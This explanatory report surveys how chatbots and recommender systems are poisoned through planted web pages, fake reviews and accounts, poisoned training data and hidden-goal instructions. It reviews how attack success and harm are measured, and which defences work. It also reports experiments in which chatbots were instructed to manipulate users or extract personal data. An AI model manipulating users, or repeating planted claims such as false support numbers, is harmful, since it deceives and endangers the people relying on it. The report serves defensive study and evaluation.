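The best-known dispute about planted propaganda concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed part of the network in February 2024. The sites attract few human readers, yet they publish more than three million articles a year, according to an early 2025 estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation. The project suggested that one purpose might be to get Russian claims into language models' training data and answers, which it called "LLM grooming".

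NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and posed as someone who wanted to spread it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from a separate test.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 |
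|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | About a third | 5% |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two tests are closer on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated its claims. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard included requests from a user who wanted disinformation, and complying with such a request is a different failure from misleading an honest user. In the later study, most of the answers that cited Pravda sites described them as unverified or disputed.

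Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited the network mainly because better sources were missing. The chatbots tended to cite it when answering narrow questions on subjects that reputable news organisations had hardly covered. Its claims rarely appeared in answers on well-covered subjects, where they should also have appeared if the network had changed the models' answers in general.

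This is good evidence against a strong version of the grooming theory, in which the volume of text alone changes a model's knowledge, but it does not show that the planted pages had no effect. Exploiting a data void is also an attack, as in Guerra and colleagues' experiments, so planted pages and missing sources can both explain the same answer.

Researchers could separate the effects of training and retrieval more directly by asking the same questions with web search on, with it off, and with the Pravda pages removed from the search results. A claim that disappeared when the pages were removed would have come from retrieval. If the chatbot still made the claim without web search, it would have learned it in training, though possibly from other websites that had repeated it.

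The network's operators may want to influence chatbots, but they could have other reasons to publish so much, such as ranking higher in search engines or impressing whoever pays them.

The purpose is clearer in a later case. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in October 2026, describes a website for a fake American think tank. The Guardian had reported that the site was part of an Israeli-funded effort to make chatbots present pro-Israel arguments. The site published more than half a million words and about 100 reports in nine days. None of the 73 reports that appeared within two days had a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the foreign-policy think tank Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

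The money and the speed of publication are strong evidence of an organised attempt. To show that it worked, researchers would also need to compare chatbots' answers before and after the site appeared, or trace particular claims in the answers back to its reports. Even then, they would not know how many readers had changed their minds. Columbia Journalism Review warns that the text could become part of later models' training data, where readers could no longer see its source. Graf and colleagues found that further training can weaken planted preferences, so the text's influence on those models might fade, but they tested only small models and none of this site's claims.

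## How is the harm measured, and what do the measurements miss?

Investigators of real attacks can rarely trace an injury back to a planted page, and laboratory researchers, who know what they planted, usually stop measuring before anyone could be hurt.

An invented example shows how much can happen in between. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot a question about a supplement. The software retrieves a planted page for 2% of the questions, the chatbot repeats the page's false claim in 40% of those answers, and 5% of the people who receive the claim act on it:

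100,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 40 people

A study that skipped retrieval would report only the middle figure, as a "40% success rate". If the software retrieved the page a tenth as often, that rate would not change, but four people would act on the claim instead of 40. Even a count of the people who act does not distinguish someone who wastes $20 from someone who stops taking a necessary medicine.

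*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine what a system produces, human-interaction tests examine how its output affects the people who use it, and systemic tests look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared sources of information. In the supplement example, retrieval and repetition belong to the capability layer, and people's decisions to the human-interaction layer. Most studies of attacks cover only the capability layer.

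### Hit ratio and exposure

Researchers usually measure attacks on recommenders by the hit ratio, the share of users shown the target item. The result depends on which users they count. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* excludes people who have already interacted with the item. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the AlignPoison attack, count only users whose latest choice was a particular popular item. They estimate the overall effect by multiplying the success rate in that group by the chance that a real user belongs to it. If 2% of users had just chosen the popular item and the attack raised their hit ratio by 40 percentage points, the hit ratio across all users would rise by only 0.8 points.

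The hit ratio also treats first place and twentieth place alike, although people are more likely to notice the first. Mao and colleagues therefore add measures that give more weight to higher positions. One, NDCG, scores a single target item as 1 / log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place and about 0.23 for twentieth. Another, the reciprocal rank, falls from 1 to 0.05 over the same range. Both weights are assumptions about attention, so they do not show whether anyone looked at the item, clicked on it or bought it.

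A target item can appear in people's lists even without an attack. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), the target items appeared in 1.0% to 1.5% of users' top-20 lists before any poisoning, so a hit ratio of 2% after an attack would be a gain of only 0.5 to 1 percentage points. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues subtract the hit ratio of an unpoisoned model on the same user histories.

Studies that measure only promotion can miss attacks that demote a safe product or a recall notice. *Poison-RAG* (2025), which altered the descriptive tags on items, found it much easier to demote popular items than to promote obscure ones.

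### Attack success rates

Most chatbot studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A comparison is sound only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure them accurately.

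Studies often differ in how many attempts they allow an attacker. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The higher figure matters if the attacker can keep trying, but a patient who asks one question faces the 5% risk.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Guerra and colleagues counted answers that used a planted page or only listed it as a source, and reported a rate of 31%. The study of simulated medical consultations counted unsafe treatment recommendations and reported 94.4%. Because the two rates measure different outcomes, they do not show which attack is more dangerous.

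Many studies do not define harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but 23 gave no definition of harmful output and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on an automatic evaluator to judge which outputs were harmful.

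### Automatic evaluators

The simplest evaluators search a reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and count any other reply as a successful attack. This method cannot distinguish a false support number from the correct one, because neither reply contains a refusal.

Toxicity classifiers score how abusive a text is likely to seem. They are useful for attacks that make a chatbot insult people, but they can overlook dangerous advice in polite language. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) used the Perspective classifier to score Reddit replies to people who were being stalked, and treated the scores only as signals of possible harm. They relied on human raters to find damaging advice that wasn't abusively worded, such as telling a victim to reset a phone immediately, which can destroy evidence or alert the stalker.

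Other evaluators are classifiers trained to recognise harmful replies, or LLM judges, which are language models instructed to rate replies. Wan and colleagues tested eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two small models under attack, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand. The table shows the share of replies that the researcher and two of the evaluators counted as harmful.

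| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Whether Llama 3 appears safer than the other model could depend on whether a study uses only the HarmBench classifier, which favors Llama 3, or only OpenAI Moderation, which favors the other model. The two models hardly differed by the human labels. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 refusals from Llama 3, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the human labeler considered harmful, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. Both tools are therefore poorly suited to attacks that plant false claims.

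An attack's measured success rate also depends on the score at which a reply counts as harmful. One LLM judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a fictitious product or company and checking whether its name appears in the answer. This measures the attacker's influence more reliably, but it doesn't measure how harmful the answer is.

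### How often do judges agree with people?

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared an LLM judge with human raters on 500 replies. They agreed on 90.8%. Given how often each chose "safe" and "unsafe", chance alone would have produced agreement on 51.2%, so:

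kappa = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.81

In 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge flagged a reply that the human raters considered safe. The judge therefore counted 45.2% of the replies as unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the raters. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found similar agreement in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.84 when judges and people chose only between safe and unsafe.

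Judges did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels of replies from four models under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. But this test was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

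Easy cases can inflate an evaluator's agreement with a human. In the data from Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and nearly all of these came from failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the human labelled harmful. An evaluator that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the human 95% of the time but missed every successful attack.

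*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. If the reported rate is 80% but only 30% of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 24%. In one comparison, an attack that tried many versions of each request had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate, because it gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake.

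Human labels also have limits. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model went along with a harmful request, regardless of whether its instructions would have worked. Wan and colleagues point out that a person may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country because they cannot check it.

### Harmful advice without an attacker

Experts can recognise dangers that an automatic evaluator or an ordinary reader would miss. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot advice on technology-facilitated abuse, in which an abusive partner uses phones, accounts or trackers to control someone. The researchers, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took or adapted questions from online forums and earlier research and put them to four systems. Two were general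 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were chatbots for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The researchers did not attack the systems, and their instructions to the general models stressed the victim's safety.

Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from organisations that support victims. They found that 86% fell short on at least one of the three. The share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Many answers failed to warn that changing a device or account could alert the abuser and lead to worse violence. Some recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware already on the phone.

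On a sample of 30 answers, the raters' agreement about safety had a kappa of 0.73. The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse whether they could follow the advice. Some found the answers overwhelmingly long, and some worried that following them could provoke the abuser. The researchers did not track what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

Tabassum and colleagues compared chatbots with other places where victims look for help. In September 2025, they put 50 questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and another support chatbot, HopeChat. They also rated relevant web pages from Google and relevant Reddit threads for the same questions.

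| Source of advice | Share with damaging guidance |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 17.3% |
| Reddit threads | 13.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 19.6% |

These differences are small, and the Reddit figure comes from only 30 threads, so they do not show that chatbots are more dangerous than the alternatives. The chatbot rate is lower than in Prakash and colleagues' study, but this does not show that chatbots have improved, because the two teams used different questions, models and definitions of unsafe advice. Even trained raters can disagree about risk. When three of them judged whether chatbot answers took account of dangers such as escalation, their agreement was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. It was 0.71 on a statistic that is less sensitive to one answer being much more common.

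*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, an app that offers a simulated friend or partner. A language model played nine users, including people with depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress. Each simulated user first chatted with Replika about everyday life, then brought up high-risk situations, 25 in all. GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, although the study's breakdown by type of user gives about 14%. The same test on another companion app, Character.ai, gave 35.7%.

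The share of harmful replies varied widely between scenarios. It was 62.5% in a scenario about making up for eating and zero in four scenarios about anxiety. Most harmful replies were warm and supportive. In one, Replika promised to support a user's plan to eat nothing for a day. Human labels matched GPT-5's on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If about 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling all of them harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. The labels also did not separate minor harm from severe harm.

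These studies show why attack experiments need a baseline. If 25% of a chatbot's answers are damaging when it retrieves a planted page, but 20% are damaging without the page, the attack has added only five percentage points. The baseline must come from the same chatbot, questions and evaluator. Replika's 15.2% could not serve as the baseline for an attack on ordinary users, because Juneja and Lomidze chose vulnerable people and risky subjects.

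### What do people do with manipulated answers?

Researchers need human participants to find out whether people act on harmful output. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones. Participants considered hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to the assistant.

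In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives the neutral assistant's rate there as both 28.3% and 35.8%, but the difference is large either way. One manipulative assistant had a list of psychological tactics and the other had only a hidden goal, yet they were about equally effective. At least three-quarters of participants in each manipulated group found the assistant helpful.

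Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and make a decision involving real money. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by country and topic.

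Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, but this frequency did not consistently predict how much people changed. Even an accurate count of manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured an actual loss of privacy instead of a hypothetical choice. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with either ordinary instructions or instructions to draw out personal information. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. Over 90% of their users disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who saw an optional form.

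The malicious chatbot that offered sympathy and shared stories got less information than the blunter ones, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot. They also lied to it less. Of the 40 participants the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had used the blunter chatbots and four had used the sympathetic one. Counting disclosures alone would therefore overstate the success of the blunter approach. In this attack, harmful replies cause a loss of confidentiality by persuading users to reveal their own secrets rather than by leaking stored ones.

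All three experiments used chatbots with a hidden or one-sided goal, so they are most relevant to a hostile deployer. A planted page may affect only one sentence of an otherwise honest answer, and these results cannot show how many people would act on that sentence. For recommenders, Cosley and colleagues found that manipulated predictions changed people's ratings, but this does not show that they would change what people buy.

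Akbulut and colleagues say they used small stakes because researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm. Researchers could safely test planted recommendations by giving people a little money and measuring whether they pay more for an inferior but harmless product. That test would not show how many people would take a dangerous drug.

The table shows how far the main studies followed the path from attack to injury.

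| Study | System | Route | What it measured | Injury measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | Film recommender | Fake users | Predicted ratings and places in the top 40 | No |
| Yang and colleagues, 2017 | Live recommendation features | Fake visits | Lists in which promoted items appeared | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Recommenders | Fake users | Share of users shown the item | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative recommender | Fake histories | Rise in hit ratio after a popular item | No |
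| Xing and colleagues | Feed read by an AI agent | Planted posts | Posts shown and liked | No |
| Hao and colleagues | Recommenders with agent memories | Item text and fake users | Share of users shown the item | No |
| Zendel and colleagues | AI agents that choose a service | Fake reviews | Provider the agent recommended | No |
| Weeks and colleagues | Chatbots that learn from users | Poisoned conversations | Toxic replies | No |
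| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | LLMs that give medical advice | Poisoned fine-tuning or hostile instructions | Dangerous recommendations | No |
| Alber and colleagues | LLMs | Poisoned pre-training data | Harmful medical content | No |
| Souly and colleagues | LLMs | Poisoned pre-training data | Gibberish after a trigger | No |
| Modi and colleagues, 2025 | Commercial LLMs | Hostile system prompt | Answers with health disinformation | No |
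| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Deep-research agents | Planted comments | Retrieval, and reports that named a fake item | No |
| Guerra and colleagues | Live chatbots | Planted web pages | Answers that used or listed the page | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Search agents | Planted search results | Recommendations of the attacker's product | No |
| Netcraft | Live AI search | Malicious websites | Answers with malicious links | No |
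| Couch-Friedman | Google search | False support number | One traveller's experience | An attempted $4,500 charge; AI's role unclear |
| Prakash and colleagues | Chatbots | No attacker | Expert ratings of advice | No |
| Tabassum and colleagues | Chatbots, web pages and Reddit | No attacker | Damaging guidance | No |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Companion chatbots | No attacker | Harmful replies to simulated users | No |
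| Sabour and colleagues | Chatbot | Hostile instructions | Hypothetical choices | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot | Instructions to pursue a hidden goal | Beliefs and low-stakes decisions | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | Chatbots | Hostile instructions | Personal data disclosed | Partly: real disclosure, but no criminal use |

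## Which defences work, how well, and at what cost?

An operator can defend a system at four points: the data it learns from, the text it reads before answering, the answer itself, and the person who receives it. A stricter defence at any of these points usually also blocks more legitimate material.

### Detecting fake accounts

In their June 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues divide recommender defences into filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, and robust training, which limits the influence of any fake data that remains. Some filters learn from labelled examples of fake accounts. Others look for groups of accounts that behave alike, or estimate how likely each account is to be fake.

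Many filters examine only ratings and clicks. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses the items' titles and descriptions. The first stage, which takes little computation, flags accounts that closely resemble another account or mostly choose unpopular items. A small language model then assesses whether a real person would plausibly have chosen the items in each flagged account's history. The model was trained with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for flagging a real one.

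The researchers tested six kinds of attack on film, news and clothing data, with one fake account for every 100 real ones. The table gives the range of average results across the three datasets.

| Detector | Fake accounts caught | Real accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticShield | 99.4–100% | 0.07–0.51% |
| CBS | 77–95% | 1.6–1.8% |
| GAGE | 40–89% | 5–25% |
| PCA-VarSelect | 21–34% | 17–44% |

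SemanticShield was trained on examples of the same six attacks used in the test, which made the test easier. However, it also caught 97% to 100% of the fake accounts from two attacks that were not in its training data.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 real accounts and 1,000 fake ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.51%, the detector would flag 510 real accounts along with nearly all the fakes. But some attacks need far fewer fake accounts. With only 50, the detector would still flag 510 real accounts, about ten for every fake. An operator that deleted every flagged account would also delete real customers' honest ratings, including any warnings about a dangerous product.

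Attackers can also adapt. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that five detectors caught 57% to 92% of the fake accounts in earlier attacks, but only 26% to 35% when the accounts coordinated and adapted. SemanticShield was not one of the five. Mao and colleagues tried an existing detector on their own attack, which needs very few accounts, and it rated the fake profiles no more suspicious than real ones.

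### Fake reviews

A review's text is often not enough to show whether it is fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people recognised AI-written fake reviews no better than chance. Language models almost always classified the reviews as genuine, so they wrongly flagged few genuine reviews but also caught few fakes.

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by using evidence beyond the text. The system, which runs at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days and the accounts, devices and internet addresses connected with them. A language model then uses this evidence to produce a verdict and an explanation.

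In a test on JD.com reviews, JARVIS found 90.1% of the fakes, and 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were fake. The company's previous system scored 83.0% and 95.3%. In live use, JARVIS found 27% more fake reviews and cut the time staff spent on each manual check by 75%. JD.com acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to human reviewers.

Removing the evidence about accounts and devices reduced accuracy more than removing the related reviews. An attacker would therefore benefit most from using separate devices and connections, but this would make each fake review more expensive. Honest reviews can also look coordinated, for example if passengers injured on the same boat trip all complain from their hotel's network. If the system removed their reviews automatically, later customers would not see the warning.

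### Training a recommender to resist fake data

One kind of robust training discards or gives less weight to the examples that the model predicts worst, because fake behaviour often doesn't fit the usual pattern. But a genuine warning may not fit it either. If hundreds of buyers rate an electric heater 5 and one rates it 1 because the plug smoked, the model will predict a rating near 5. The rating of 1 then has the largest error, so the method could discard it first.

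Adversarial training prepares the model for an attack instead. It shifts the users' and items' vectors slightly in the direction that increases the model's error most, then trains the model to perform well with and without the shift. The training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) + λL(θ + Δ), where Δ is the worst shift of size ε or less

L is the model's error, θ is the set of vectors, and λ controls how much the shifted case counts. A larger ε gives more protection, but it can make recommendations worse for people the attack would never have reached.

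Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, found that a given attack affects only a minority of users. The most vulnerable are those whose behaviour the model fits best, because it also picks up the false connections between their past choices and the attacker's item. The researchers therefore used larger shifts for these users during training and smaller ones for everyone else. In their tests, this improved recommendations by 12.36% and reduced the attacks' average success rate by 21.53%, which is far from complete protection. Wang and colleagues warn that robust training often needs more computing power and can be hard to combine with accurate recommendations.

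*PORE* (2023) offers a mathematical guarantee that if an attacker adds no more than e fake users, at least r of the items a user would have seen without the attack stay in the list, whatever ratings the fake users give. This protects most of the good recommendations but doesn't necessarily keep a harmful one out. If r is 7 in a list of ten, for example, the attacker could still fill three places, any of which could promote a scam shop.

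### Removing abuse from a chatbot's training data

Optimus, the defence that Cheruvu and colleagues developed, protects a chatbot when its operator fine-tunes it on conversations that may contain planted abuse. It works in four steps:

1. A safety-trained language model judges whether it would be safe to continue each conversation. If not, Optimus flags the example.
2. A language model writes a polite reply to replace each flagged one.
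3. The operator fine-tunes the chatbot on the corrected data.
4. Further training compares the two replies to the same message and makes the chatbot more likely to give the polite one.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 2 Chat gave harmful replies to toxic messages. The "subtler harm" column covers replies that agreed with toxic remarks, expressed prejudice or ignored signs that the user was at risk.

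| Training | Abuse | Subtler harm |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| All four steps | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Data never poisoned | 8.8% | 13.1% |

Removing flagged examples was not enough because the chatbot still learned from those the classifier missed. The replacements and the final comparison also teach it what to write instead.

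In another test, the researchers repeated Weeks and colleagues' attack on DD-BART, a chatbot that learns from its users' conversations. Optimus cut the chatbot's rate of toxic replies to toxic messages from 54.8% to 0.6%, while the filter from Weeks and colleagues' study reduced it to 18.1%.

The researchers also tested Optimus against attackers who knew about it. One attacker added text designed to fool the classifier. The classifier then missed many more toxic examples, but the finished chatbot gave harmful replies only 7.9% of the time. The most successful attacker made the model that writes the replacements produce toxic ones. Optimus still reduced the rate of harmful replies from 50.1% to 17.3%, slightly above the 13.1% for a chatbot trained on unpoisoned data.

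Fine-tuning took 2.49 hours with Optimus and 1.22 hours without it, not counting the time to write the replacements. The study also left out harmful medical advice, which is a more serious limit. The classifier might miss a politely worded recommendation of a dangerous drug combination, so these results do not show that Optimus would stop that kind of poisoning.

### Screening listings before a recommender reads them

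*GuardAgent* describes a detector for manipulated product and business listings. To develop the detector's written rules, a language model goes through pairs of honest and manipulated listings and tries to pick the manipulated one. After every three mistakes, it compares the pairs it got wrong and revises the rules. To check a new listing, the detector applies the rules, looks up the three most similar past examples and gives a verdict with an explanation.

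The detector caught 88% of manipulated listings on Amazon data and 68% on Yelp data, and wrongly flagged 3% and 1% of honest ones. A language model given only a simple instruction caught 32% on Amazon and 17% on Yelp. The detector was weakest against attacks that replace words with synonyms, because ordinary titles also vary in their wording. This weakness is serious because synonym replacement had worked well in earlier attacks on these recommenders.

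The reported accuracy implies that about half the test listings were manipulated. If only 1,000 of 100,000 listings were manipulated, at the Amazon rates there would be 880 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the flagged listings would be honest. *GuardAgent* recommends human review before decisions with serious consequences, which here would mean checking 3,850 listings. If the platform hid them all automatically, many honest sellers would lose customers.

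The detector also caught every example of DrunkAgent, an attack it had not trained on. But the published example is conspicuous because it contains explicit commands and rows of exclamation marks. The study did not test an attacker who knew the detector's rules and rewrote a listing until it passed. It also did not test false claims in measured language, such as an invented safety certificate, which may match none of the rules about exaggeration and odd punctuation.

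### Checking where a claim comes from

For chatbots that retrieve documents, a reranker gives some protection with little overhead. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it stopped most injected instructions but did much less against plain disinformation. Separating instructions from data does nothing against disinformation such as a page that gives a false telephone number.

Operators can also favour reputable sources. Attackers get around this by hacking those sources, as they did when they put false airline support numbers on government and university websites. A stricter check would accept a claim only from a source with the authority to make it. For example, the software could take an airline's support number only from the airline's own website.

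This approach suits facts with a clear owner, such as support numbers, log-in addresses and official recall notices. It is less useful for questions such as which heater is safest, because the manufacturer has a reason to hide faults. A company's website may also contain comments from strangers, so the software must distinguish an official help page from a forum on the same site.

Strict source checks, like the corroboration rule for safety claims, can hide true reports. The first customer to report a smoking plug has no official authority, so it would be safer to show the report as unverified than to hide it.

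### Why output filters miss a false number

A filter works best when the harm is visible in the text, as it is in insults or instructions for making a weapon. But suppose two polite answers tell a customer to call the same bank, and differ only in that one gives the bank's telephone number and the other gives a fraudster's. A filter that examines only the text has no basis for blocking one and allowing the other. Making it stricter would not help, because the text doesn't show which number is the bank's.

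Filters can also miss harm that depends on the conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues measured how much of the subtler harm two common tools detected.

| Harmful reply | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic remark | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| Expresses prejudice | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Ignores signs that the user is at risk | 36.5% | 19.7% |

A cheerful reply might be harmless in most conversations but dangerous after someone has mentioned self-harm. The study used these tools to screen training data, but an operator who used them on a chatbot's replies could expect similar gaps.

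Filters can also block useful answers. In Wan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A filter could similarly flag an overdose warning, because the warning has to name the drug and may have to state the dangerous amount.

A filter can catch a false number only if the operator gives it outside information. It could extract each telephone number or link from an answer and compare it with a trusted directory, much as researchers have screened medical answers against a database of established facts. The directory needs constant maintenance. If it is out of date, the filter will block a company's new number, and if it omits small businesses, their customers may get no number at all. When the filter cannot confirm a number, the chatbot could tell the customer to check their card, contract or ticket instead.

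### Do warnings and visible sources help?

A warning can protect someone only if the system shows it. Chatbots usually gave no warning in Guerra and colleagues' tests of invented claims or in Podqi's tests of shopping advice.

It is less clear how many people would act on a warning, because none of the studies of planted pages compared what people did with and without one. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people in the manipulated groups found the assistant helpful. This is somewhat concerning, since people who do not notice a problem have little reason to check an answer. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* found that being confident did not guarantee that people judged reviews accurately, so advice to "use your judgement" would probably help little.

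Showing sources lets careful users check a claim, but it can also make a false claim look better supported. A link to a university website may reassure a traveller who doesn't know that a fraudster has hacked the site. Perplexity once listed a phishing page as its first source for a bank's log-in address. Source notes would therefore be more useful if they included more than a link, such as whether a support number came from the company's own contact page.

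Warnings can be false alarms, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that a real product was genuine. If every answer carries the same warning, users also cannot tell which ones need checking. A specific instruction is probably more useful than a general warning because it gives users a way to find the error. For example, a chatbot can tell them to compare the number with the one on their bank card.

### Which other security measures carry over?

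Defences for confidentiality have an advantage over defences against false answers, because the operator usually knows which secrets it holds and can restrict access to them and search outgoing text for them. It cannot list every false telephone number or bad piece of advice in advance. Defences for integrity can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that the original contents were true.

| Measure | Usual purpose | Use against harmful answers |
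|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps strangers away from secrets and settings | Protects system prompts and private document stores, but not open review forms or the web |
| Limits on leakage | Prevent the system from revealing secrets | Hiding a recommender's scores makes some attacks harder, but does not make a false answer true |
| Signed data | Shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it | Can confirm a bank's official number, but a fraudster can sign a false page too |
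| Logs | Show who changed or used a system | Can connect a harmful answer with the page or setting that caused it |
| Limits on actions | Prevent a compromised program from doing more damage | Can stop a chatbot from emailing strangers or buying an item without approval |

Access control would have been the most relevant defence in Grok's May 2025 incident, when someone changed its instructions without authorisation. Requiring a second person to approve changes could make such an attack harder, but it would not stop twenty people from posting false reviews through a form open to everyone.

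If the operator logs which passages the software retrieved for each answer, it can find a planted page, remove it from the system and warn the people who received the false number. Logs can limit the number of harmful answers, but they cannot prevent the first one. They may also contain customers' medical or financial questions. Keeping them longer makes an attack easier to trace, but gives an intruder more private information to steal.

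## Who has to act when an attacker causes the harmful answer?

Whether harmful output counts as a breach of integrity affects who deals with it. Suppose a researcher tells a company that its chatbot gave out a fraudster's phone number. If the company treats this as a security flaw, its security staff investigate and may pay the researcher a reward, but if it treats the number as bad content, the report may go to another team and the researcher may get no reward.

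### Rewards for reporting flaws

Large AI companies run "bug bounty" programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When OpenAI launched its program in 2023, it excluded reports about the content of its models' replies unless they showed a separate security impact, according to the trade publication TechTarget. OpenAI explained on the program's page that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

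OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for some issues that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers planted text that, in at least half of attempts, hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they "facilitate direct paths to user harm" and the researcher can identify specific fixes.

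A page that contains only a false support number doesn't hijack an agent, so it would have to qualify case by case. OpenAI could take the specific step of removing the page from its search results, but the fraudster could publish another. If OpenAI applied the 50% rule to false answers, the rule would also exclude many of the attacks described earlier, such as a planted comment that reached 31% of one research agent's reports.

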